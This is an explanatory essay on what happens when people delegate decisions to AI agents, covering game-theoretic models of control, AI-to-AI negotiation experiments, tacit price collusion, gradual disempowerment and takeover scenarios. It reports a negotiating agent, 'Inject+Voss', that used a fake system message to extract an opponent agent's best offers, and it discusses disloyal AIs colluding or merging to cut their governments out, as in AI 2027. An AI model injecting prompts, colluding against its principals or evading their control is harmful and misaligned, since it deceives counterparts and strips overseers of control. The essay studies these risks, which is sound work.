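All three timetables are efficient. The compromise ranks first with equal weights, and North Line's favourite ranks first if North Line counts four times as much. Individual alignment is 1 in both cases, because multiplying an AI's payoffs by four doesn't change its preferences.

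With the unequal weights, North Line's favourite timetable would win no matter what South Line wanted. North Line prefers it to the compromise by 3 points, which count as 12, while South Line can prefer the compromise by at most 10. South Line's board would have complete control of its AI but no control over the outcome, because the AI could faithfully adopt the board's every new wish without changing the timetable.

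Whoever sets the weights therefore has power over the result, even if every AI is loyal. Sourbut and colleagues leave open where the weights come from, but suggest the principals' instructions, exchange rates between goods and the returns on different resources as possible sources. A developer whose model runs on both sides might also set them, for example by training the model to consider certain divisions fair.

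Nobody needs to write the weights down, because nearly every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum, and the weights may just describe the deal the agents struck. In that case, a change in South Line's wishes could shift the weights, and South Line might have more influence than in the example, depending on how the agents bargain. Even equal weights are not neutral, because somebody has to decide that ten points for one board are worth the same as ten for the other.

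Full cooperation in this sense can leave a player worse off than no cooperation. Each car gets 3 in the equilibrium, but when the two take different roads, the one on the beachfront road gets only 2. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would refuse this arrangement unless it got something in return, such as the autobahn next time.

### Would the principals have done better in person?

The main objection to reading Lemma 2 as a warning about AI is that people would have faced the same game. If ministers with the same payoffs chose the patrols themselves, both would send out their ships and get 1. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, reaches a related result about contracts between principals and agents that other players cannot see. Such contracts do not change which Nash equilibrium outcomes are possible, provided that principal and agent have the same preferences over income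 and effort and everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between them.

The objection is correct about the patrols. Both governments do badly, but neither has lost control to a machine. If one of them came to value restraint for its own sake, its AI would hold back and the outcome would change. If both did, neither side would patrol. The result depends on both governments in the ordinary way, and each has as much influence over it as it would have without an AI.

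Lost welfare is therefore a poor measure of lost control. A principal can do badly while keeping her influence, as the governments do. She can also do well without any influence if her AI's fixed habits happen to suit her.

Comparing each game with the same game played by the principals makes the effect of delegation clearer. If the passengers chose for themselves, the first would never do worse by taking the beachfront road, and the second would never do worse by taking the autobahn, so they would probably get 4 and 6. When the cars choose, the passengers get 2 and 3. The governments get 1 each whether they or their AIs play.

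Real ministers do not always follow the payoffs. A minister might hold back her ships because she has given her word to her counterpart, and an AI that considered only the military benefits would overlook that promise. Training can also produce greedy behaviour that nobody intended. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this happened when language models each learned to pursue their own objective in a social dilemma. Another training method, which takes account of how the agents' interests relate, taught models the best strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competitive pressure may drive deployed systems towards aggressive equilibria.

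Delegation can also help people cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which a group had to reach a shared goal or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when participants chose a ready-made agent or programmed one. In experiments where people could later revise their programs, they kept aiming for the target and seemed less affected by a bad first round than people playing without agents. But the review cites other studies in which delegation made people more selfish or led them to cheat.

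One way in which delegation can help is by making promises credible. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove that if everyone knows the agents' contracts, any efficient outcome of the original game can become the only equilibrium of the game with delegation. (Their equilibrium is a stricter kind that also rules out empty threats.)

Visible instructions can matter. Suppose each government publicly orders its AI to hold back if the other government has published the same order, and to patrol otherwise. Both AIs then hold back, and each government gets 100. A government that published any other order would face patrols and get at most 1.

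The arrangement fails if either government can secretly replace its AI, because that government would then get 101 by patrolling while the other held back. Each government must therefore give up secret revocation, though it could keep a right to revoke openly with enough notice for the other side to respond. The two governments gain control over what happens at sea by accepting this limit on their control of their own AIs.

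*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a scheme called renegotiation, in which the agents' programs first work out what their default moves would produce. If that result is inefficient, they switch to an outcome that leaves every principal at least as well off. This protects a principal from sacrifices like that of the car on the beachfront road. But there may be several such outcomes, and whoever chooses among them decides how to divide the gain.

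### What the model leaves out

The principals in the model never act, so they cannot take a decision back. In the driving and patrol examples, letting them do so would solve the control problem but not the cooperation problem. Suppose the first passenger could take the wheel. With the other car on the autobahn, she would get 4 instead of 2 by choosing the beachfront road, so she would step in if stepping in itself took less than 2 off her payoff. The second passenger would then gain 3 without doing anything. A minister who took over the patrols would gain nothing, because patrolling would still be her best move.

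Without this option, the model cannot represent the difference between a passenger who chooses not to take the wheel and one whose car has no wheel, and standby control depends on that difference.

Individual alignment also compares preferences in only one situation. The AI that always favours full ships scores 1 while its board wants full ships, even if it would ignore the board changing its mind. Sourbut and colleagues say a principal has control when its agent acts in line with its preferences, so control in their sense is weaker than effective control.

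The model also includes only the principals' payoffs. Two shipping lines whose AIs cooperate perfectly might keep freight rates high at their customers' expense. A price war that costs both boards most of their profit could benefit those customers, so more cooperation between agents is not always desirable.

Finally, each principal in the model has her own agent. Sourbut and colleagues leave other arrangements, such as several principals sharing an agent, to future work. If North Line and South Line rented the same AI, it might easily avoid a price war, since it would be choosing both companies' moves. But it would also have to weigh the two boards' interests against each other, and neither board could tell from the AI's obedience how it weighed them.

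## What happens to the principals when their AIs bargain with one another?

Principals who let their AIs negotiate often decide for themselves whether to accept the finished agreement, a step called ratification. North Line's board signs the large port contracts, and the two heads of government sign the patrol treaty. Ratification is a weaker safeguard than it looks. No deal can take effect without the principal's consent, but a principal who can only say yes or no is comparing the deal with having no deal, so she may accept one she likes much less than others the agents could have reached.

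In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiations as two-level games. Negotiators bargain over a draft at one level, and at the other each country decides whether to ratify it. Putnam called the agreements a country would ratify its "win-set". A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. A small win-set can be an advantage, because a negotiator can ask for a better deal on the grounds that parliament would reject a weak one. A principal can therefore influence the terms just by being hard to please. But Putnam also recognised that negotiators have aims of their own, and a large win-set gives them room to pursue those aims.

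Ten years earlier, the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal had shown how much someone can gain from being the only one who can make a proposal. In their model, an official who wants high public spending offers voters a single budget. If they reject it, spending drops to a fixed fallback level. The official proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback. The further the fallback is below what voters want, the larger the budget they will accept.

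### A treaty that neither government would have written

Suppose the patrol treaty sets only the width, in nautical miles, of a strip along the border where neither navy may patrol. There is no strip now, so the status quo is 0. Government A's ideal width is 4 miles and Government B's is 6. Of any two widths, each government prefers the one closer to its ideal.

Government A would accept anything between 0 and 8 miles, because every width in that range is closer to 4 than 0 is. Government B would accept anything between 0 and 12. Both would therefore sign any treaty between 0 and 8.

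Now suppose that both AI agents run on the same model, which leans towards wide strips, and that they propose 7.5 miles. Government A signs because 7.5 miles is closer to its ideal of 4 than no strip would be (3.5 miles away rather than 4). Government B signs because 7.5 miles is also closer to its ideal of 6 (1.5 miles away rather than 6). Yet both governments would rather have 6 miles, which is 2 miles from A's ideal and exactly what B wants. They would both prefer any width between 4.5 and 7.5 miles to the one they agreed to.

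The governments do badly on the counterfactual test. With these agents, each government would sign a 7.5-mile treaty as long as its ideal was above 3.75 miles. The treaty would be the same whether Government A wanted 4 miles or 7, and whether Government B wanted 5 or 10. Their wishes rule out some treaties, but within a wide range they do not affect which one the agents write.

This power depends on how bad it would be for the principal to refuse. If a 3-mile strip already existed, Government A would accept only widths between 3 and 5 miles, so the agents could not get more than 5. North Line's board can be choosy about a port contract if the old one stays in force until it signs a new one, but it will sign almost anything if refusing would leave its ships with nowhere to unload.

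Human diplomats can exploit ratification in the same way, but two diplomats from rival states seldom share an aim that neither government has. Two agents built on the same model might share one, and they would not have to conspire, since each could find the same draft reasonable. Two faithful agents would have no reason to propose 7.5 miles, because both of their governments would prefer less.

### Giving principals more than a yes or no

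A right to make counter-proposals would remove most of the agents' power. Suppose the proposal is 7.5 miles and either government can offer a change, which takes effect if the other accepts. Government B could offer 6 miles, or Government A could offer slightly more than 4.5 miles, and the other government would accept. Either result would be much closer to what the governments want.

There are reasons to deny principals the right to amend deals their AIs negotiate. The US Congress has at times agreed to vote on trade deals without amending them, because other countries are reluctant to make concessions that a legislature might then rewrite. Each amendment also has to be renegotiated with the other side, which can take human negotiators months. AI agents could redraft a treaty in minutes, so delay is a weaker reason to prevent their principals from amending it.

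Another safeguard is to ask the agents for several drafts, but this helps only if the drafts really differ. Agents that wanted a wide strip could offer 7.3, 7.5 and 7.7 miles. This is the agenda control that Boudreaux calls practically invisible. Letting each government add one option of its own would be more useful.

The heads of government could also talk to each other. If A's agent reports that B insists on 7.5 miles while B's agent reports the same about A, one phone call would expose the problem. This check is easy when the treaty is a single number. But a real treaty might have two hundred clauses that affect one another, and the leaders could be unhappy with it but unable to find the better version.

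### Which bad deals would a signature stop?

Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other show two kinds of failure, and ratification is much better at stopping one than the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and was not allowed to sell below it, and the buyer's agent was not allowed to exceed its budget. The nine models tested, which included GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are all old now.

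Some agents broke these limits. The worst was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, which went over budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. The best models did each less than 0.4% of the time. Other negotiations ran the maximum 30 rounds without a deal, sometimes because the buyer's agent kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models and found that the strongest no longer made this sort of mistake. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents for a supplier and a retailer, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They instructed the agents to reject any contract that would lose their side money. In the weakest group, which included GPT-4o-mini, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. The figure was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for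 the flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

A principal who checks contracts before signing can catch a loss-making one by comparing the price with her limit, but a deal that is acceptable yet worse than it should have been is harder to notice. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers' agents five different budgets for the same products. When the budget was at or above the retail price, the agents tended to accept the first offer that fitted it, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. The largest average discount for any budget was almost nine percentage points above the smallest. Some of this gap may arise simply because a buyer with little money can only complete a purchase at a large discount.

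Some buyers' agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Often the seller's agent had asked about the budget, and the buyer's agent had revealed it despite an instruction not to unless necessary. The seller's agent then based its price on the budget. As in the treaty example, the result depended more on what the principal would tolerate than on what she wanted.

Weaker agents also got worse terms without breaking any limit. Compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, buyers with a weaker agent paid about 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker agent accepted prices 7% to 14% lower. The 14% is probably the figure that Stanford HAI reported as lost profit, but it is a fall in the sale price, so the seller's profit would have fallen by a larger percentage.

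### How agents divide the gains

Liang and Xu could also measure how good the agreements were against a benchmark from game theory. The retailer's agent knew whether demand was high or low, while the supplier's agent knew only that high and low demand were equally likely. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which both sides draw the right conclusions from each other's offers and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

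| | AI agents | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible gains achieved, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share achieved if each round of delay costs something | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The agents therefore wasted little except time. The last row probably exaggerates the waste, since a round between AIs takes seconds and few companies would lose much by waiting two more rounds. Liang and Xu treat that row as a stress test.

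How the agents divided the gains depended heavily on which company had made the model. When the same model represented both sides under the same instructions, the retailer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When flagship models from different companies bargained with each other, swapping their roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Using a more capable model did not always help, since Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to another company's flagship.

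This qualifies the lesson of Project Deal, where people with a stronger Claude model got better prices. A stronger model in the same family may well do better, but between families the vendor can matter more than the model's strength. The format also affected the outcome. When GPT-5-mini could send only numbers, not messages, the retailer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, so a retailer might lose money because of the format without realizing it.

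Still, one instruction had a larger effect than any of this. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value both sides would lose with each round of delay. These figures accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that the experiment's design produced. A principal can choose the figure in her agent's prompt, whatever she would actually lose from delay, and this gives her a powerful way to influence the result. But in the experiment both agents knew and could trust both figures. A real supplier would have good reason to exaggerate its patience, and the retailer's agent would have reason to doubt the claim.

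### Friendly agents and stolen secrets

In the largest experiment of this kind, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, using whatever strategy they liked (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). The agents negotiated over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job offer in a round-robin tournament, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. (According to Liang and Xu, a later version lists 182,812 negotiations and 286 people.) The competition took place by mid-2025, so its results come from old models.

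Another AI model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). Warm agents did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals. But when a negotiation covered several issues and ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents reached deals less often but got better terms when they did.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents kept walking away from it. The agent behaved as its author intended, but the tactics did not get her what she wanted because the other side could refuse. Which style suits a principal depends partly on her alternatives if a negotiation fails. A seller with three other buyers waiting, for example, can risk a few failed negotiations.

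The warm prompts may also have been better in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that warmth itself helped. The competition's ranking also rewarded agents for leaving the other side satisfied, so a principal who cares only about her own profit would have ranked them differently.

One highly successful agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means tricking an AI into treating outside text as an instruction. It sent the opposing agent a fake system message asking for three of that agent's offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. The message promised that the answers "will not be visible to me", but Inject+Voss then used them to bargain. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 12% on that measure.

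This is especially dangerous for principals who rely on ratification. If an opponent learns the worst terms North Line's board would sign, it can offer exactly those, and the board's right to refuse then gives it almost no protection. The board might not suspect a problem, because the contract would be within the limits it had set.

### Should principals stay in the negotiation?

The obvious remedy is for principals to take part in the bargaining instead of waiting for a final draft. *Choose Your Agent* tested this with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently, so trades could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on the player's draft move. A delegate moved for the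 player, who could not stop it. Players could also ignore the AI and move by themselves.

When asked which kind of help they would choose again, 44% of participants preferred the adviser and only 19% the delegate. But groups earned the most when they had the delegate. Human-only groups in an earlier study achieved 53.7% of the possible gains. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the coach 2.6, and the adviser 0.6.

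The evidence for the delegate's advantage is weak. The p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correcting for tests of three kinds of help, so the advantage could be due to chance. The AI also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left less thinking time for players who had to review its advice but did not affect those who had handed over the move.

The researchers attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. Players with the coach kept their first decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time. Changing the AI's advice often cost money in this game.

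Whether the filter is a fault depends on what people want. The researchers had fixed the value of every chip, so acting on any other consideration counted as a mistake. Outside a laboratory, a principal may change a proposal because of something her agent does not know, such as a promise to a partner. *Choose Your Agent* acknowledges that the smaller, more even trades people prefer may help to build trust. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, also found that people do not judge a negotiation by profit alone. When 20 people were asked to choose the better of two negotiations, profit predicted their choices less well than a score that also counted how far the price had come down and whether the buyer got the product she had wanted.

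As a compromise, *Choose Your Agent* suggests a veto window, in which the AI's move takes effect after a short delay unless the user stops it. This would make delegation safer. As with ratification, though, the user could block a bad trade but not replace it with a better one, unless she could also edit the AI's move.

### High prices that nobody ordered

AIs can also reach an arrangement that suits all their principals but that none of the principals chose. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the profit each price will bring in each situation. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they learned to charge well above the competitive price.

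Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the formula

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit under normal competition and πᴹ is the profit if the firms set prices together like a monopolist. In most of their simulations, Δ was between 70% and 90%. If North Line would earn 10 a day under competition and 20 as half of a monopoly, a Δ of 80% would give it 18.

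To find out what kept prices high, the researchers made one program undercut the other. The second program cut its own price in response, and over the following rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels, so undercutting was unprofitable. Human cartels enforce their agreements in a similar way, but these programs had not made an agreement, so economists call their behavior tacit collusion.

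Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin later argued that such programs may end up with high prices because they explore too few alternatives, not because they have learned a clever strategy. Customers pay the same either way, but if this explanation is right, a better program might charge less. There is also some evidence from German petrol stations, which Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had no list of users, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

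Language models need much less time to reach high prices. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4, now a very old model, set prices in a similar simulated market. The agents were charging more than the competitive price within a few hundred rounds, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of those instructions affected how high the prices went.

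If this happened to North Line and South Line, the boards would still have standby control over the high freight rates, provided that they knew about them. If North Line's board wanted lower rates, it could order its AI to cut them, and South Line's AI would probably cut its rates too.

The principals might not know what their AIs are doing. A board that sees good profits may think demand is strong, and it has little reason to investigate. Its lawyers might not warn it either, because competition law in the US and the EU mainly targets agreements between firms, and here there would be none. The work on language models also suggests that harmless-looking phrases in a board's instructions could raise or lower prices, in which case the board would affect prices in ways it could not predict or control.

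So tacit collusion is a poor example of power passing from humans to AIs, because the main losers are the customers and the boards could end the arrangement if they wanted to. But it does show that AIs can settle into a stable arrangement without a contract, a conversation or a decision by any human. They could also settle into one that the boards would not like.

### Could AIs make a deal that leaves humans out?

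In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) compared AIs with companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they may miss good deals because each side hides information. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because two AIs could create a third that pursued a combination of their goals and didn't need managers with goals of their own.

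*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can. This would undermine the economist Robin Hanson's hope that, if AIs need law and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, the same rules could protect humans. Hanson compares a future with very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, where good laws matter more than whether the inhabitants share one's values. But AIs that could merge might not need law or property rights.

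If the two governments' AIs were loyal and merged, the merged AI would keep both navies at home, which would benefit both governments. But neither government could then reverse that decision alone. An AI that one government can shut down or rewrite at will is an unreliable partner in a merger, so competition might favour AIs that nobody can shut down.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, shows how a merger could go wrong. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty to end an arms race. Both countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, which the governments believe will keep the peace for them. But neither AI is loyal, and the successor serves a compromise between the AIs' own goals. The leaders ratify the treaty and the public celebrates, but the successor later kills nearly everyone. The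 scenario is fiction and provides no evidence that this will happen, but it illustrates how principals could lose effective control through an agreement they had validly approved.

One reply is that such a deal requires both AIs to be disloyal. An AI that wanted what its government wanted would gain nothing from a bargain that left its government out, and would have good reason to expose the other AI's offer. In the scenario's other ending, the American AI is loyal, and the treaty does not end in disaster for humanity. However, if their developers had used similar training methods, two AIs could easily be disloyal in the same way, so the chance of both failing may be much higher than if the failures were independent.

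The AIs would also need a way to hold each other to the deal. No court would enforce a secret agreement to cheat two governments, and each AI might do better by breaking it once the other had acted. Advocates of the merging argument answer that AIs could inspect each other's code. This would help today's models little, because nobody can reliably predict from a language model's weights what it will do in a new situation. Current AIs also cannot merge their goals in Dai's sense, and people might see the ability develop gradually and have time to react. But the pricing programs kept their prices high only through the prospect of retaliation, so AIs that deal with each other every day might not need to read each other's code.

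Finally, the principals would have to be unable to check the treaty. Each government would have a strong interest in catching the other's AI in a trick, and could ask human experts or an AI from a different developer to study the text. It could also have a second pair of agents, built on different models, negotiate the same treaty. If the second pair agreed on 5 miles instead of 7.5, the governments would know what to ask about. This comparison would fail if all available models had the same leaning, or if the treaty was so complicated that the governments could not tell which differences mattered.

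These replies make a deal like the one in *AI 2027* considerably less likely, at least with AIs like today's, but they are less reassuring about the 7.5-mile strip. To propose it, the agents need only a slight preference for wide strips, not a plan to betray anyone. They also don't need a way to hold each other to the deal, because the governments will enforce the treaty once they have signed it.

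## Does competition push principals to hand over decisions?

A board that dislikes how its AI bargains could have people do the bargaining instead, but how practical that is depends partly on its rivals. If South Line's AI answers a port within seconds, North Line may lose the slot while its directors are still reading the offer. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such competitive pressure could lead humans to lose their influence over firms and states, even if no AI seizes power or disobeys an instruction.

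### From a faster rival to a dependent board

As AIs get better at choosing investments and suppliers, a firm that lets its AI decide can act sooner than one whose managers must approve each choice. The firm can also copy its AI for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly so far that they can no longer compete.

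A firm can then save money by cutting human review. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a board has less reason to stay informed as its agent improves, even without a rival. A rival adds a penalty for being slow. If North Line's directors spend an hour on every port contract and South Line's do not, investors who notice the difference in profits may move their money to South Line.

The board's ability to take over can also decay. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people for work they expect AIs to do later. If North Line hires no junior freight analysts now, it will have few senior ones in ten years. The board would keep the right to take pricing back but lack the staff to do it. Losing this ability matters more than delegating pricing, because a board that delegates but can still take over may have standby control.

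There is some evidence that skills fade this way. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The patients differed between the two periods, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.

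*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar decline in public institutions. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement to save money, it loses some of its capacity to judge, until rebuilding that capacity would cost more than the institution has reason to spend. In Sahoo's simulation, procedures for contesting AI decisions delay this point from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These figures come from equations Sahoo assumed, not from data, so they are not a forecast.

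The pressure also varies between decisions. A company gains a lot by letting an AI set freight prices many times a day without waiting for a director, but it gains little by deciding to buy a ship in seconds instead of weeks. North Line's board could therefore lose control of prices and slots but still choose the fleet, which would leave the board with a good deal of influence over the company.

### The production web

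In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined where such competition might end. In his story, companies discover that software that recommends business decisions can also manage their staff directly. Companies that do not use it fall behind. The most automated companies strike deals with one another fastest, and eventually those in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing form a "production web" that can run without any company outside it.

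The web sells people so many cheap goods that nobody can show a court it has done harm. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and other things that humans need but machines do not.

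Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, the companies automate engineering before management. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract them and enjoy a boom. Stricter countries then loosen theirs too, or lose importance. Critch calls this kind of process robust, because it continues when one participant drops out, and agent-agnostic, because it does not matter who carries out which step. If North Line's board refused to automate, another company might take over its routes.

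In one of his shorter stories, two countries each build a system that detects attacks and retaliates automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, each country puts people between the detector and the weapons but publicly orders them to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. The same malfunction produces a false report, and they start the same war. These people have nominal control over the weapons but, because of their orders, almost no effective control.

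These stories can show that an outcome is conceivable, but not that it is likely. In the production web, competition explains why the companies automate, but Critch attributes their harmful aims to training that rewarded productive business practices and left nobody able to tell what the AIs were pursuing. A company whose AI was loyal to its shareholders could automate just as fully and pay them the profits, and those shareholders would presumably want it to preserve drinking water. Loyal AIs could still ruin a shared resource if each company gained by using it up before the others did, as in the naval patrol example, where obedient AIs left both governments with almost nothing.

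### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about states. Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff the army and run the administration. A government that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who might refuse an order or join a revolt.

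AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI companies produced most of a country's income, its government could tax them and would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or productive. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace soldiers who might disobey. Politicians might still pass laws but ask AIs which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing ones mean. States that kept human officials and soldiers could fall behind rivals that replaced them, so even a government that valued its citizens' influence would be under pressure to reduce it.

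The main historical comparison is with "rentier states", which fund themselves from oil or similar income instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments are more independent of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The historical evidence is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and did not find that relying on oil and minerals generally made them less democratic. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so even the worst cases may be milder than what could happen once a state needs neither.

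Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would make citizens dependent on the state at a time when the state no longer depended on them. They also doubt that one country can protect itself by limiting AI. Such limits give up some of the economic benefit, so companies would have a reason to evade them. If only some countries adopted them, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps that would need international coordination.

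This argument is more about the people a principal represents than about the principal's control over its AI. In the patrol treaty, both governments could have perfectly loyal AIs and full control over the text while citizens lost control over their governments. Humans would still hold power on both sides, but each side might be only a handful of people.

### When giving up control pays

So far, principals have delegated because AIs are faster or cheaper. They may also gain from delegating to an agent no better than themselves, if their rivals can see them do it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in 1956 and 1960. An agent with irreversible instructions commits its principal to a course of action, and others have to adapt. John Vickers applied this to competing firms in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium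 Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out which instructions the owners would choose.

Suppose North Line and South Line each decide how much container space to offer on a route. The more they offer in total, the lower the freight rate. If the total is Q, the rate is a − Q, and each unit of space costs c to provide. Let a − c be 30. Each unit then earns 30 − Q, and a company that offers q units makes a profit of

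q(30 − Q).

If both boards decide for themselves, each company does best by offering (30 − the other's amount)/2. When each offers 10, both are making their best choice given what the other offers. Each unit then earns 10, so each company makes 100.

Now suppose North Line's board hands the decision to an AI and tells it to treat each unit as costing 7.5 less than it really does. (In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners get the same effect by rewarding managers partly for sales.) The AI will offer more space than the board would have, whatever South Line does. South Line's board knows this, so its best response is to cut back. North Line ends up offering 15 units and South Line 7.5.

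South Line's board can give an AI similar instructions. If each board chooses the best instruction given the other's, each AI treats the cost as 6 lower than it is and offers 12 units.

| | Space offered (North, South) | Earned per unit | Profits (North, South) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither board delegates | 10, 10 | 10 | 100, 100 |
| Only North Line delegates | 15, 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5, 56.25 |
| Both delegate | 12, 12 | 6 | 72, 72 |

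Each board delegates to get ahead, but each company would make 28 more if both boards took the decision back. Neither board would do so alone. If South Line's board took the decision back while North Line kept its AI, South Line would offer 8 units against North Line's 14 and make 64 instead of 72. Customers are better off when both companies delegate, because they get more space at a lower rate.

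North Line's advantage when it alone delegates comes from giving up the power to intervene. Suppose its board could still overrule the AI after South Line had cut back to 7.5 units. The board would maximize profit by offering 11.25 units, earning about 127. South Line would foresee this and not cut back, so each company would return to offering 10 units and earning 100. A board that visibly keeps standby control over its AI therefore cannot get the profit of 112.5.

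For North Line to gain, South Line must also be able to see the instructions. If it could not, it would keep offering 10 units. North Line's aggressive AI would then offer 13.75 and make about 86, less than the 100 the board could have made by itself. Fershtman and Judd assume that rivals know each other's contracts and that owners rarely change them. They argue that repeated dealings would reveal a manager's incentives anyway, and that owners would want rivals to know them.

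Instructions to an AI may be harder to make credible, because a board could announce one prompt and install another. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, studied principals who announce contracts publicly but can renegotiate them in secret. Whether an announcement still commits the principal depends on how one agent's best action changes with the other agent's action, and on how directly a rival's actions affect the principal.

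Secret instructions sometimes commit a principal too. Katz's result to the contrary depends on conditions that he thinks typically fail. When they do, he points out, contract terms meant only to motivate an agent or share risk can also commit the principal. An AI's trained habits might do the same. If South Line knew that North Line used a model with an aggressive tendency that no prompt could remove, South Line might cut back without seeing the prompt.

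The result also depends on the kind of competition. When companies offer somewhat different services and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners want less aggressive managers. A company that commits to a high price encourages its rival to raise its own, so both owners gain from delegating and their customers pay more. Two shipping lines whose AIs reset their rates all day may be closer to this case. The incentive to distort an agent's instructions also disappears as the number of firms grows. In the patrol example, a government would gain nothing by committing to patrol, because its neighbour's best move is to patrol anyway.

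Boards with few rivals could therefore have a reason to give up control regardless of how good their AIs are. But this reason applies only if others can verify that a board has given up control, and most boards would hesitate to make such a handover to an agent they did not fully trust.

### How careful users could get stuck

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) uses ideas from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, to ask when delegation becomes hard to give up. The users in the model are individuals, not firms or states. They choose among five strategies, from examining every AI output critically to accepting outputs by default. They switch strategies based on how competent the AI seems, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes.

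Users also differ in whether they care most about producing a lot, avoiding mistakes, or understanding the subject. Those who want to produce a lot tend to come to accept outputs by default. AI writing is fluent even when it is wrong, so they notice few of the errors that might have made them more careful.

When many people use AI, Hila treats the choice between checking and delegating as a prisoner's dilemma, with delegating as each person's best move. Hila describes three stable outcomes:

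- In delegation lock-in, careful users give up checking because they fall behind the majority who do not.
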